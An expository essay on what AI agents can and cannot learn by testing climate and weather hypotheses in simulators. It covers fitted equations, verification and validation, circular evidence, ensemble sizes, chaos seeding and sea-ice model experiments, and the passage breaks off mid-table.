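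The shortest sets were not the best. A set with ten terms in all fitted the monthly changes fairly well, but when the researchers ran it forward, the simulated Atlantic settled down and stopped varying. Only sets with at least 21 terms varied realistically, and the researchers chose one with 26 of the 30 possible terms. Its equation for the ocean is

change in A per decade = −0.29 − 0.18A − 1.75N + 0.67A² − 0.11N² + 0.67P² + 0.51AN − 1.72AP − 2.07NP.

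Anyone can work through this equation by hand. When the ocean's warmth is average (A = 0) and the pressure difference is one unit above average (N = 1), A falls at a rate of 2.15 per decade with average rainfall and 3.55 with rainfall one unit above average, but rises at 0.59 with rainfall one unit below average. So rainfall can reverse the relation between air pressure and ocean warmth in the equation. Products involving rainfall also appeared even in the shorter sets, which is why Nicoll and colleagues propose new feedbacks that act through rainfall.

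Those numbers describe associations, not the effects of an intervention. Nicoll and colleagues write that the equations "do not in themselves distinguish cause and effect".

The equations also lack parts that a mechanism would need. Rain releases heat into the air when it forms, and it makes the sea less salty when it falls, which can slow the currents that carry heat northwards. P stands for both processes, so the equations can't show what would happen if only one of them operated. The equations also leave out ocean currents, although Nicoll and colleagues explain the 20-year cycle in their results by the slow adjustment of those currents. That explanation comes from earlier ocean research and is only consistent with the equations. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) compares SINDy's equations with Kepler's laws, which also fitted the data without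 explaining them.

The evidence for the equations is mixed. The 20-year cycle is encouraging, because the algorithm was given only month-to-month changes and the cycle also appears in the observed pressure and rainfall. The equations also forecast ocean warmth with skill up to a decade ahead in records from 1900 to 1939, which were not used to build or choose them. One year ahead, however, they did no better than assuming that conditions would stay the same. The rainfall data, though called observations, are also weak. Before 2010 they came from a weather model that took in other measurements but not rain, and from 1982 to 2020 their correlation with a record based on gauges and satellites was only 0.4. At a conference in 2026, Nicoll and colleagues reported a more demanding check. The equations imply that rainfall is easier to predict when the Atlantic is warm, and physics-based forecasts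 showed a comparable pattern.

### A network for the planet's heat balance

Van Loon, Rugenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Weakening of the Global Radiative Feedback*, used a neural network to study how strongly the Earth sheds heat as it warms. They write

R = λ ΔT,

where ΔT is the change in the average surface temperature, R the resulting change in the balance of energy at the top of the atmosphere, and λ the feedback. A negative λ means that a warmer Earth loses more heat, which stabilises the climate. Its size depends on where the warming happens, largely because of low clouds over cool parts of the ocean. Nobody can observe R directly, so the researchers trained the network on climate simulations to estimate R from a map of surface temperatures, and then gave it maps of the real Earth up to 2025.

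For the 30-year periods centred on the mid-1990s, λ was about −3 watts per square metre per degree. For the most recent 30 years it was about −2, so each degree of warming now gets rid of about a third less heat. Here the network's output is the finding, and Duede says opacity matters in that situation. Van Loon and colleagues also had evidence from outside the network. Two physics-based models, run to 2020 and 2022, showed a weakening too, although it was more gradual in one of them. An estimate based on satellites also showed a weakening and put the recent λ nearer −1.

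Using SHAP, the researchers attributed about 30 per cent of the weakening to warming in the subtropical Northeast Pacific. But the network cannot distinguish a region that causes a change in the clouds from one where the change merely happens, since warm water in the western Pacific can affect clouds thousands of kilometres to the east. The researchers therefore ran a climate model five times with the Northeast Pacific held at its 1979 temperatures and everything else as before. With that region fixed, λ was more negative in the latest period, 1993 to 2022, mainly because clouds reflected sunlight differently. This intervention supports the claim that warming in the region weakened the feedback.

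The table compares the what-if questions that the two models can answer.

| What if … | Oxford equations | Van Loon's network |
|---|---|---|
| rainfall over the North Atlantic were lower? | They give a rate of change, but not the effect of an intervention | No answer, because rainfall is not an input |
| the fresh water in rain never reached the ocean? | No answer, because one term covers all effects of rain | No answer |
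| El Niño had not affected temperatures? | No answer | It gives an estimate: λ would still have been most negative at about the same time |
| the Northeast Pacific had not warmed? | No answer | It can give an estimate, and the climate-model runs support the direction |
| clouds did not respond to the sea below them? | No answer | No answer, because it has no separate part for clouds |

The Oxford equations are far easier to read than the network, but the claim about the Northeast Pacific has better causal evidence because the researchers tested it with an intervention. Nicoll and colleagues suggest switching off terms in their equations as a future experiment. This would show what each term does in the equations, but not whether the ocean behaves the same way.

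The evidence for the Northeast Pacific has its own weakness, because the network learned from climate models and the researchers checked its answer with another climate model. Such models represent clouds by parameterizations, and differences between models account for about half of the spread in their estimates of λ. If the models share a mistake about clouds, it could affect both the network's answer and the check.

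## What does agreement with a physics simulator show?

When AI agents test their hypotheses in a weather simulator, the hypothesis and the simulator may share a mistake. Van Loon and colleagues ran the same risk when they checked one model with another. A hypothesis agrees with a simulator if the runs turn out as the hypothesis implies, for example if more storms form when the agent dries the air under the clouds. How much this agreement supports the hypothesis depends on how well the simulator represents the atmosphere and how easily a false hypothesis would have passed the same test.

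### Three meanings of "verify"

Engineers and climate modellers verify a simulator by checking whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validate it by checking whether those equations represent the world well enough for the purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) divides verification into checking that the code carries out the intended procedure and checking that the output is close to the true solution of the equations.

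The slowing ball from the earlier example shows the difference. Suppose a programmer believes that drag is proportional to speed and computes the speed v in time steps of length Δt:

v(t + Δt) = v(t) − 0.4 v(t) Δt.

For a ball launched at 40 m/s, the exact solution of the proportional law gives a speed of 26.8 m/s after one second. The program gives 25.6 m/s with steps of half a second, 26.2 with steps of a quarter and 26.5 with steps of an eighth. The error roughly halves whenever the step does, as it should with this method, which is good evidence that the program solves its equation. Nobody has an exact solution for a whole storm, but modellers can still check whether their results change less and less as the grid becomes finer.

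These checks give no information about drag. The real ball would be moving at only 19.2 m/s, so the program fails validation for fast balls. It does pass between 11 and 9 m/s, where the true and proposed laws nearly agree. Babuška and Oden (2006) say in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that engineers can verify programs with high confidence and that validation is the major bottleneck.

Descriptions of AI agents often use "verify a hypothesis" in a third sense, to mean showing that the simulator behaves as the hypothesis predicts. An agent that proposed proportional drag and ran this program would find perfect agreement, because the program contains the same law. The programmer's check of the program and the agent's check of its hypothesis would both succeed, even though the law does not describe how the ball actually moves.

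The philosopher Eric Winsberg doubts that modellers can keep verification and validation fully apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modellers sometimes choose equations because they are quick to compute, or because they offset the errors from dividing space and time into steps. A finer grid could then make the results worse by reducing the errors that the equations were chosen to offset.

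### Why a match cannot prove a model true

In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the everyday sense of showing that it is true. Proof requires a closed system, in which nothing outside the description can affect the outcome. Some mathematical systems meet this condition, but the atmosphere does not. If a model implies that the air will cool after rain, but a warm wind heats it instead, the model's account of evaporation may be right but incomplete. Modellers also lack complete input data, lose detail by averaging over grid boxes, and rely on measurements that involve assumptions.

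A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but it may be the hypothesis or any of the other assumptions needed to run the model. A match can mislead too, because different models can give the same output and errors can cancel.

Suppose, as an invented example, that evaporation cools the air under a storm by 2.5 K and cold air from higher up cools it by another 1 K, for a total of 3.5 K. A simulator leaves out the air from above but evaporates 40 per cent too much rain, so it also gives 3.5 K. If a researcher switches off evaporation in the simulator, the cold pool vanishes, whereas in the real atmosphere 1 K of cooling would remain. The simulator is therefore wrong about the effect of removing evaporation even though its forecast was right. Testing it on storms that bring down little air from above would have exposed the error, because it would have given 3.5 K of cooling instead of 2.5 K.

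If a model predicts that the air will cool by 3.5 K and it does, concluding that the model must be right is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Oreskes and colleagues accept that observations can confirm a model by making it more probable, especially if they are numerous and varied, but hold that confirmation is always partial. They also cite a review of five cases in which researchers compared a groundwater model's forecasts with what happened later. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, and modellers had fitted several of them to records too short to cover the range of natural conditions.

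Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis by this standard, so their argument doesn't apply only to simulators. The record of groundwater models is also a poor guide to the reliability of weather models, which forecasters check against the real weather every day. But the argument does rule out treating agreement with a simulator as proof. Oreskes and colleagues recommend using models to challenge existing ideas, and they warn that a model "may confirm our biases".

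### Trust for a particular purpose

Scientists still rely on simulations, often for good reasons. On Winsberg's account, a simulation starts from accepted theory, such as the laws of motion, but also depends on approximations, programming tricks and calibration. Scientists often use it where they have few observations to compare it with. Neither the theory nor the data can therefore fully justify the result. Winsberg argues that modelling techniques gain credibility over a long period, much as laboratory instruments do. For example, a formula for rain evaporation that has worked in many models has a track record independent of the study at hand.

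John Symons and Ramón Alvarado object to the related view that people may trust simulations by default, as they trust their senses or the word of an expert. They argue that confidence in experts and their methods does not automatically carry over to the instrument they build, which needs evidence of its own. This limits Winsberg's answer without refuting it, because a technique's record supports only uses similar to those in which it has succeeded. The record of weather models comes from forecasts of an atmosphere in which rain evaporates, and nobody has checked a forecast for one in which it doesn't.

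The philosopher Wendy Parker builds this dependence on use into her account of how to evaluate models. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, objects even to the idea of confirming a model, because modellers usually know from the outset that some of its assumptions are false. If a good match seems to confirm the model in general, people may trust its other results where they shouldn't. She proposes to test whether the model is adequate for a purpose. Roughly:

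*A model M is adequate for purpose P in context C if people who use M in that context are very likely to achieve P.*

The context includes the user, the method and the circumstances. In Parker's example, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use a model to predict whether the sea will rise above a dangerous level in the next 48 hours. The same model might be inadequate for another purpose or another user. When an AI agent runs a weather model, both the user and the purpose change. A model that works well for an experienced meteorologist may mislead an agent that picks unsuitable parameterizations. The agent is also using the model to find out whether one factor affects another, and skill at forecasting rain is only indirect evidence that the model can show this.

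Climate scientists have made a similar distinction in practice. Some recent climate models projected much more warming than decades of earlier research had suggested. According to the conference abstract *When is a model inadequate for a purpose*, scientists gave some models less weight or excluded them when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a simulation is an experiment. Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter*, argues that simulation studies are material experiments in a straightforward sense, since they involve a physical computer. Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge*, treats them as arguments in which the computer derives consequences from assumptions. Parke (2014), in *Experiments, Simulations, and Epistemic Privilege*, denies that experiments in general give better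 evidence than simulations. Parke's position suits the study of storms. A cold pool of salty water in a laboratory tank is physical, but no rain evaporates into it, whereas a simulator at least represents that process. Whether or not the study counts as an experiment, the researcher has to show that the thing being manipulated resembles a storm in the respects that matter.

### Finding the faulty part, and understanding the whole

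Johannes Lenhard and Winsberg argue in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010) that when a complex climate model gives a wrong result, it is extremely difficult or even impossible to find which part caused it. Part of the reason is what they call fuzzy modularity. The cloud, ocean and land components affect one another throughout a run, so modellers can't work out how the whole model behaves by testing each component alone. Modellers also add kludges, makeshift code that improves the model as it stands at the time. Later components come to depend on these kludges, which makes them hard to remove.

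In *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, O'Loughlin (2023) replies that modellers do find such errors. When new emissions data made one American climate model too warm, scientists ran the model nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the main cause to the way it produced clouds. O'Loughlin grants that Lenhard and Winsberg could still ask whether the clouds caused the warming alone or only in combination with other components. He answers that if this question counted against every diagnosis, no evidence could bear on their claim.

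O'Loughlin's example shows that tracing errors is possible but can take a lot of work. The modellers knew something was wrong because the model was too warm. An agent whose hypothesis agrees with a simulator has no such warning, and so no obvious reason to do 300 runs to look for an error.

People can be unable to explain a simulator's results even when it has no serious errors. In *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005), Held wrote that scientists include as much as they can when they simulate the climate, but simplify it to understand it. He compared this with biology, where researchers learn about humans by studying bacteria, fruit flies and mice. Climate scientists have no such series of simpler natural climates to study, so Held urged them to build a hierarchy of models and study how the models' behaviour changes as they add or remove one source of complexity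 at a time.

For the dry-air hypothesis, such a hierarchy might start with a single column of falling rain, then add one storm over flat ground, and end with a full weather model. If extra storms appear only in the full model, something in that model besides evaporation must contribute to them. An agent that runs only the full model would find the extra storms but not learn that something else contributes.

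### When the hypothesis and the simulator share a source

Suppose an AI system has read in many papers that rain evaporates faster in drier air, and proposes this as the first link of its mechanism. The simulator's developers drew on the same research. Their formula makes evaporation increase with the amount of extra water vapour the air could hold, so the simulated rain has to evaporate faster when the AI system dries the air. The agreement is therefore not new evidence about rain.

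In *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, Parker (2020) describes simulation results as higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that someone has collected other evidence about the hypothesis. A simulation of evaporation can inform someone who has never studied the subject, because its formula is based on measurements of real drops. But a person who already knows those measurements would count them twice by treating the result as further evidence, and so would an AI system that took its hypothesis from the papers reporting them.

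Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let M mean that the mechanism is true and A that the simulation agrees with it. Then

P(M | A) = P(A | M) P(M) / [P(A | M) P(M) + P(A | not M) P(not M)].

Suppose that the mechanism has a probability of 0.3 before the run, taking the literature into account, and that a true mechanism would agree with the simulator 90 per cent of the time. If a false mechanism would agree only 20 per cent of the time, agreement raises the probability to

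0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66.

Now suppose the simulator contains the same mistaken ideas as the literature, so that a false mechanism would agree with it 70 per cent of the time. After agreement, the probability that the mechanism is true is 0.27 / 0.76 ≈ 0.36, hardly more than before the run.

| Chance that a false mechanism agrees | Probability after agreement | Probability after disagreement |
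|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The middle row also shows that a biased simulator can still be useful. Because the simulator is biased toward agreement, its agreement barely changes the probability, but its disagreement cuts the probability by more than half. This supports the advice of Oreskes and colleagues to use models to challenge existing ideas.

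These numbers are invented, and nobody can look up the real ones. Researchers could estimate the chance of false agreement by running known false mechanisms through the simulator and counting how many pass. But the estimate would probably be too low for mistakes that experts still believe, since those are the ones most likely to be built into the simulator. Parker similarly recommends asking whether the result would have been unlikely if the hypothesis were false, a question she takes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test. She thinks much evaluation of simulations is little more than putting their output next to observations.

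Running a second simulator helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the top row's figures, agreement with two independent simulators would raise the probability to 0.90, from 0.66 with one. But simulators often share formulas, and sometimes code. If the second wrongly agreed in 80 per cent of the cases where the first did so wrongly, the probability would be only 0.68.

In *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, Duraisamy (2025) warns that simulations introduce their own biases and argues that AI systems for science will always need human judgement. Human judgement is at best a partial remedy for circularity, because the experts have read the same papers.

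### Can a simulator surprise the people who built it?

The usual reply to the charge of circularity is that modellers know their equations but not everything that follows from them. The formula for evaporation applies to one box at one moment. Whether cold pools help storm clusters last depends on millions of boxes interacting over many hours, and the answer is not written anywhere in the program. Going by the literature, the Sahel's storm clusters should die sooner without their cold pools, but Maybee and colleagues did not find this in their simulations, so their simulator was not just repeating the literature.

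The philosopher Mary Morgan argued that simulations cannot surprise people the way experiments can. Parke disagrees, because researchers cannot foresee every consequence of a program and often use code written by others. Adrian Currie defends a narrower version of Morgan's claim, that one kind of surprise arises only when theoretical knowledge comes into contact with the world. This distinction fits weather models, where a run can reveal an unexpected consequence of known physics but not a process that the program omits. For example, if a program fixes the number of particles on which cloud droplets form, no run can show that smoke changes a storm by adding more of them.

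So the charge of circularity applies more to some links in a mechanism than to others. In the dry-air proposal, the program's formula almost guarantees that drier air leads to more evaporation. Agreement that stronger cold pools lead to more storms is stronger evidence, because the formula doesn't guarantee that result.

A result that emerges from many interactions can be an error that simulators share, even if the result is unexpected. The moist ring around simulated cold pools may be an example, since it was hard to find in real ones at Hamburg. If real cold pools often lack the ring, an agent that claims the ring triggers storms could be wrong even if the claim matches the results of several simulators.

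### Clouds, and an error that most climate models share

Clouds are the best-known weakness of climate models. Quanta Magazine's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* (2026) says they make it particularly hard to tell how hot the planet will get. Low clouds cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, while thin, high clouds tend to warm it by trapping heat. A small error in modeling how either kind responds to warming can therefore noticeably change a projection.

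The difficulty starts with the size of the boxes, which are often about 100 km wide in a climate model. Suppose the air in one half of a box has 90 per cent of the water vapour it can hold, and the air in the other half would have 104 per cent if none condensed. A cloud forms in the second half, but the average is 97 per cent, so a program that used only the average would form no cloud. Modellers therefore add a formula that estimates how unevenly moisture is spread within the box. They can adjust it until the simulated cloud cover matches today's satellite pictures, but the match does not show that the simulated clouds will respond correctly to a warmer sea.

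Other parts of a climate model have better support. Held points to the code that computes how heat radiation passes through clear air, which scientists check against far more detailed calculations based on laboratory measurements. He saw little agreement about the best formulas for moist convection, the rising of damp air that produces storm clouds. In an illustration from a simplified global model, three such formulas gave distinctly different bands of rain near the equator. Simulators with boxes a few kilometres wide, like the one Maybee and colleagues used, now compute the larger updraughts directly, but they still need formulas for droplets and ice. Agreement with a simulator is therefore stronger evidence for a link that depends on clear-sky radiation than for one that depends on how drops grow.

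Climate models also make errors in sea temperatures, not just in clouds. In 2026, He, Clement and colleagues compared 542 simulations from more than 50 climate models with measured sea temperatures from 1950 to 2014 (*Climate models exaggerate greenhouse gas impact on recent interhemispheric temperature patterns*). They subtracted the average temperature of the southern seas from that of the northern seas. On average, this difference grew in the models, because the northern seas warmed faster, but it shrank in the measurements. The measured trend was lower than about 99 per cent of the simulated ones, or about 97 per cent with two other temperature records, so chance variation is very unlikely to explain the mismatch.

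He and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to a feedback between wind, evaporation and sea temperature. Where the wind weakens, less water evaporates, so the sea keeps more heat, and the resulting warming in turn affects the wind. In most of the models, greenhouse gases set off this feedback in a way that warms the northern seas more than the southern ones, and they conclude that the models exaggerate the effect. In the simulations with greenhouse gases alone, changes in radiation warmed the two hemispheres about equally. Clouds would act through such changes, so they do not seem to be the main cause of the mismatch.

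The mismatch is better established than its explanation. To separate the effect of greenhouse gases from that of air pollution, He and colleagues used a statistical method that works for this period but not for the years after 1980 alone. They also suggest that the planet may be less sensitive to carbon dioxide than many models imply, because the most sensitive models had the largest mismatch. But they could not reliably estimate that sensitivity, because nearly all the models had a trend of the wrong sign.

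An AI agent could easily have made this mistake. If it had proposed that greenhouse gases made the northern seas warm faster than the southern ones after 1950, it could have tested the idea in dozens of climate models, and nearly all would have supported it. Even a check against real data could have seemed to confirm the idea if the agent had used land temperatures instead of sea temperatures, because the same models matched the observed difference between north and south on land.

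### What agreement establishes

If a hypothesis agrees with a carefully run simulation, researchers can conclude that:

- the hypothesis is compatible with the simulator's equations under the conditions they tested;
- changing the factor has the stated effect in the simulator, provided that an ensemble of runs rules out chance;
- the hypothesis has passed a test that it could have failed, unless the program's formulas guaranteed the result;
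- the hypothesis is more probable than before, by an amount that depends on how easily a false one would have passed.

They cannot conclude from agreement alone that:

- the real atmosphere works in the same way, which only observations can show;
- no other mechanism would have produced the same result;
- every relevant part of the simulator is correct, since errors can cancel;
- the effect would persist with other parameterizations or in another climate;
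- five simulators that agree provide five independent pieces of evidence;
- anyone understands why the simulator gave the result it did.

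## How is one causal link tested in a simulator?

Testing a causal link in a weather model by comparing control and perturbed runs takes more runs and checking than one might expect.

Suppose an AI system proposes that wet soil can move a thunderstorm. Evaporation from the soil uses up solar heat that would otherwise warm the air, and the storm forms along the edge of the cooler air. The system predicts that wetter soil in an area 200 km across would make tomorrow's storm pass farther south.

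### Predict first

Before running the simulation, the tester should write down the expected direction and size of the effect and the results that would count against the claim. Otherwise, almost any change in the storm can look like support. For example, if the storm moved north, someone could say the cool air had pushed it away.

A hand calculation can often supply the size of an early step. Suppose the wetter soil evaporates an extra half a millimetre of water by mid-afternoon. That is half a kilogram per square metre, and evaporating it takes about 1.25 million joules. The lowest kilometre of air above that square metre weighs roughly 1,150 kg, and each kilogram needs about 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. If the sunshine stays the same and the missing heat comes entirely out of this layer, the temperature changes by

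ΔT ≈ −1,250,000 / (1,150 × 1,000) ≈ −1.1 K.

If the simulated air cooled by 0.1 K or by 5 K, that would need explaining, even if the storm moved in the expected direction. The storm's shift is harder to calculate than the cooling, so suppose the AI system uses similar past cases to predict a shift of 40 km.

### Change the soil and nothing else

Wetting the soil only in the chosen area is a better test than wetting it across the whole map, which would alter the large-scale weather that steers the storm. Even local wetting can have unintended effects. In some models wet soil is darker than dry soil and absorbs more sunlight, which would warm the air. The tester can hold the soil's brightness constant so that the runs isolate the effect of evaporation.

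The next step is to confirm that the change took effect by reading the soil moisture back from the simulator's output. The program may have ignored the edited input, or rain on the first night may have soaked the soil in both runs, leaving little difference in moisture by the time the storm formed. In either case, a finding of "no effect" would not show whether soil moisture affects the storm.

Both runs should start from the same weather and use the same grid, code and conditions at the edges of the map. But the tester must let the air temperature change in response to the soil. If the program kept it the same in both runs, the soil could not affect the storm in the way the AI system claims.

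### Follow the effect and vary its cause

The tester should record the evaporation and the air temperature as well as the storm's position. If the storm moves south but the air over the wet soil is no cooler, the mechanism was wrong even though the forecast was right. The evaporation should also change before the temperature does, and the temperature before the storm's path does.

Further runs can make the soil 1.5 times as wet as in the control, twice as wet, or drier. A real effect will usually grow with the change and reverse when the soil is drier. It need not grow in proportion, because adding water to soil that is already soaked cannot increase evaporation much.

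The tester then repeats the comparison with other parameterizations, such as different formulas for turbulence near the ground or for the growth of raindrops. Each perturbed run needs a control run with the same formulas, because mixing them could hide the effect of the soil. As an illustration, Duda (2017) cites earlier work in which different estimates of the initial soil moisture changed rain forecasts about as much as different formulas for storm clouds did in coarser models. If the storm shifts with only one set of formulas, the claim depends on whether that set is the right one.

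### Why one pair of runs is not enough

The atmosphere is chaotic, so the small differences between two runs would eventually give them different storms even if the soil had no influence.

In weather models this happens sooner than the physics allows. Ancell, Bogusz and colleagues (2018) report in *Seeding Chaos* that any difference between two runs quickly introduces tiny errors into every variable the model computes, and that these errors cross the whole map at many times the speed of sound. The errors seem to come from how the program calculates the way quantities vary from place to place. It uses values from many neighbouring grid boxes, so each time step can carry an error across several of them. Ancell and colleagues could not prevent this in WRF, the model that TianJi uses, even with filters meant to smooth out such errors.

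The errors start at around a millionth of a degree and grow fast where air is rising and forming clouds and rain. An error that size reaches a whole degree after about 20 doublings, so if it doubled every hour, it would get there within a day. Ancell and colleagues found that within a day, one run can have an area of heavy rain or a rotating thunderstorm that the other lacks. They warn that researchers may mistake such differences for a physical effect of whatever they changed.

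An earlier test shows how this could mislead someone studying soil. For a 2017 poster, *The Effects of Numerical Noise on Perturbation Experiments*, Ancell changed the soil moisture far from a group of storms in a WRF simulation of 20 May 2013. After 40 minutes, the temperature near the ground 2,000 km away had changed by about a hundred-thousandth of a degree. The signal had travelled at about 3,800 km an hour, roughly three times the speed of sound. Rainfall began to differ two to three hours into the run, very likely because the errors had grown inside the storms.

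In *The Issue of Chaos Seeding within Experiments* (2018), Ancell, Bogusz and colleagues mention soil moisture because researchers change it to study how irrigation affects weather far downwind. They expect the errors to matter little where the air is dry. For storms, they suggest two statistical methods that may separate the real effect from the noise.

The tester can also check for the errors by how fast they spread. If the wind blows at 50 km an hour, air from the wet soil needs ten hours to reach a storm 500 km away. Waves in the air can arrive sooner, but no physical signal travels through the air faster than sound. If the storm changes before anything from the wet area could have reached it, the soil did not cause that change.

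### How many runs does the storm need?

The usual remedy is an ensemble, a set of many runs of the same experiment with tiny differences at the start. The tester runs one ensemble, or arm, with the normal soil and another with the wet soil, then compares their averages.

Suppose that chance alone spreads the storm's position with a standard deviation σ of 60 km, and that the wet soil moves the storm by δ = 40 km. A single pair of runs would show a shift in the wrong direction about a third of the time. If the soil had no effect, a single pair would still show a shift of 40 km or more in either direction 64 per cent of the time.

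With n runs per arm, the difference between the two averages varies by chance with a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). Testers commonly ask for a 5 per cent significance level, meaning that an experiment on a factor with no effect would give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. They also commonly ask for 80 per cent power, which is the probability of detecting the effect if it is real. To meet both standards, the true effect must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times as large as the chance variation in the difference. Rearranging gives

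n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

= 2 × 7.84 × 60² / 40² ≈ 35.3,

so the tester needs about 36 runs per arm, or 72 in all. Because the effect appears squared, an effect of 20 km would need about 142 runs per arm.

| Runs per arm | Smallest shift that counts as significant | Chance of detecting a true shift of 40 km |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 166 km | 8% |
| 5 | 74 km | 18% |
| 15 | 43 km | 45% |
| 36 | 28 km | 81% |
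| 100 | 17 km | over 99% |

The table assumes that the tester already knows the standard deviation, which one could not estimate from a single run per arm. It also shows why small experiments lead to exaggerated estimates. With five runs per arm, only a measured shift of at least 74 km passes the test, so any shift that passes overstates the true effect by at least 85 per cent.

Even 36 runs per arm mainly establish the direction of the shift. A measured shift of 40 km would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 12 to 68 km, which is too wide to distinguish a shift of 40 km from one of 20 km. Narrowing the interval to 10 km either side would take about 277 runs per arm.

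Short experiments can need fewer runs. If each perturbed run starts from exactly the same weather as one of the control runs, the storms in the pair stay similar for a while, and much of the chance variation cancels. Let ρ be the correlation between their positions. The formula then becomes

n = 2 (1 − ρ)(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ².

With ρ = 0.9 it gives only 4 pairs, but a real test would need a few more because four pairs give a poor estimate of the spread. The advantage disappears once the errors have grown and ρ has fallen to zero. Long runs with many storms can also partly replace an ensemble. Maybee and colleagues had only one pair of runs for the Sahel, but could average over all the storm clusters in 40 days.

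The tester should also fix the number of runs in advance. If the tester checks the result after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as it is significant at the 5 per cent level, the test will give a false alarm about 14 per cent of the time when there is no real effect. An AI agent that can order new runs by itself could easily make this mistake.

### Sea ice in many models

Climate scientists have used ensembles on a large scale to study how the loss of Arctic sea ice affects weather farther south. Earlier experiments had disagreed, and it was unclear whether this was because the models differed or because the researchers had used different setups and too few runs. *The Polar Amplification Model Intercomparison Project (PAMIP) contribution to CMIP6* (Smith, Screen and colleagues, 2019) sets out a common design. Every modelling group imposes the same sea ice and sea temperatures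 and makes at least 100 year-long runs of each main experiment. The runs within an experiment differ only by tiny changes at the start.

Some experiments change the sea ice and keep the sea temperatures at their baseline, while others do the reverse. *Causes and consequences of Arctic amplification elucidated by coordinated multimodel experiments* (Screen, Audette and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results. Over the North Atlantic, losing sea ice weakens the westerly winds at high latitudes and strengthens them farther south, while a warmer ocean has broadly the opposite effect. Changing both at once could therefore produce little effect and lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that neither matters.

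The separation is not perfect. In runs without a simulated ocean, researchers also warm the water where the ice has gone, since leaving it at freezing point would make little sense. They fix sea temperatures everywhere else, which stops the ocean from responding, and Screen and colleagues report that this may make some effects too weak. Models with a simulated ocean let it respond, but researchers have to keep forcing the ice back to the level they want, which can add artificial heat to the climate. They can measure the effect of this heat with further simulations and subtract it.

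The project also recorded intermediate steps. Less ice lets the ocean warm the Arctic air, which reduces the temperature difference between the Arctic and the latitudes to its south. Westerly winds then weaken on the northern side of the jet stream, the band of strong wind high above the ground. Changes in air circulation strengthen the winds on its southern side, and the jet shifts towards the equator. The jet shifted in this direction in 16 atmosphere models, though by different amounts. By following each step, the researchers could link some of these differences to how strongly storms reinforce the shift in each model.

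A hundred runs were too few for many questions. Peings, Labe and Magnusdottir (2021), in *Are 100 Ensemble Members Enough to Capture the Remote Atmospheric Response*, ran one model 300 times with each amount of ice and split the runs into three groups of 100. The North Atlantic jet moved significantly towards the equator only in the first group, and the North Pacific jet became significantly stronger only in the second.

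Part of the trouble comes from testing every point on a map. At the 5 per cent level, about one point in twenty will pass even if the ice has no effect anywhere. Peings and colleagues therefore also used a stricter rule. It sorts the p-values, each of which is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no effect, from smallest to largest. A result counts if its p-value is no larger than the largest pᵢ for which

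pᵢ ≤ (i / N) α,

where i is the position in the list, N the number of tests and α a chosen limit, here 0.1. With 1,000 points, for example, the ten smallest p-values all count if the tenth is at most 0.001. The rule removed some results that the other groups failed to reproduce, but not all of them. In related experiments where the ice was also thinner, the stronger North Pacific jet passed the stricter test in the third group and was absent from the first.

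Peings and colleagues also ran a second model 200 times with each amount of ice. The clearest response was over Siberia and the north-west Pacific in the first hundred runs, but over the North Atlantic in the second hundred. Anyone who compared a hundred runs of one model with a hundred of the other could therefore have mistaken a chance difference for an effect of the models' physics. The same risk applies when an AI agent repeats a test with other parameterizations, so each version needs its own ensemble. Testing the soil claim with three parameterizations, with 36 runs in each of two arms, would take 216 runs.

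The number of runs needed depends on the variable being measured. Liang (2020) compared seven models and found that changes in Arctic sea ice explained about 21 per cent of the winter variation in air temperature but only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in air pressure. Within the Arctic, separating the ice's influence from chance took more than 40 runs for temperature and more than 100 for pressure. Using too few runs always overstated the ice's influence, because chance variation that remained in the average counted as an effect of the ice.

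Screen and colleagues, who ran two models about 2,000 times, estimate that more than 400 runs are needed for winds over a whole season and a thousand or more for regional weather extremes. Increasing the number of runs from 100 to 400 halves the uncertainty, and cutting it to a third takes 900.

Larger ensembles cannot make up for a narrow choice of starting conditions. Winds high above the equator switch between easterly and westerly roughly every 14 months. When the UK Met Office ran separate ensembles for the two phases, sea ice loss weakened the stratospheric winds around the pole during the easterly phase but not the westerly one. An ensemble that started entirely in one phase would have estimated the effect precisely for that phase without showing whether it differed in the other.

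### A finished run can still be wrong

All these methods assume that each run did what the tester wanted. In *AI CFD Scientist*, Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system that runs simulations of flowing air and water. They found that a program can finish without an error message even though it used the wrong shape for an object or produced output full of zeros. They therefore had an AI model that can read images inspect pictures of the simulated flow before the system accepts a result.

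One of their tasks shows how the check helps. When air flows over a step, it separates from the surface and reattaches farther downstream. The system ran simulations with four turbulence formulas to see which best predicted the distance from the step to the reattachment point. All four runs finished, but the program that measured the distance gave negative values, three of them identical. The image check flagged the problem, and the system declined to rank the formulas. Two general-purpose AI research systems got positive distances and reported rankings without comparing them with any experiment. Declining was the right decision, although it left open which formula predicts the distance best.

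Somasekharan and colleagues then tested the check on four simulations that had already passed it. They made five copies of each simulation, planted a different kind of fault in each of four copies, and left the fifth clean. This gave 16 faulty cases and four clean ones.

| What they changed | Flagged by the check |
|---|---|
| Deleted a requested output | 4 of 4 |
| Asked for a value that the output contradicted | 4 of 4 |
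| Overwrote or damaged output data | 4 of 4 |
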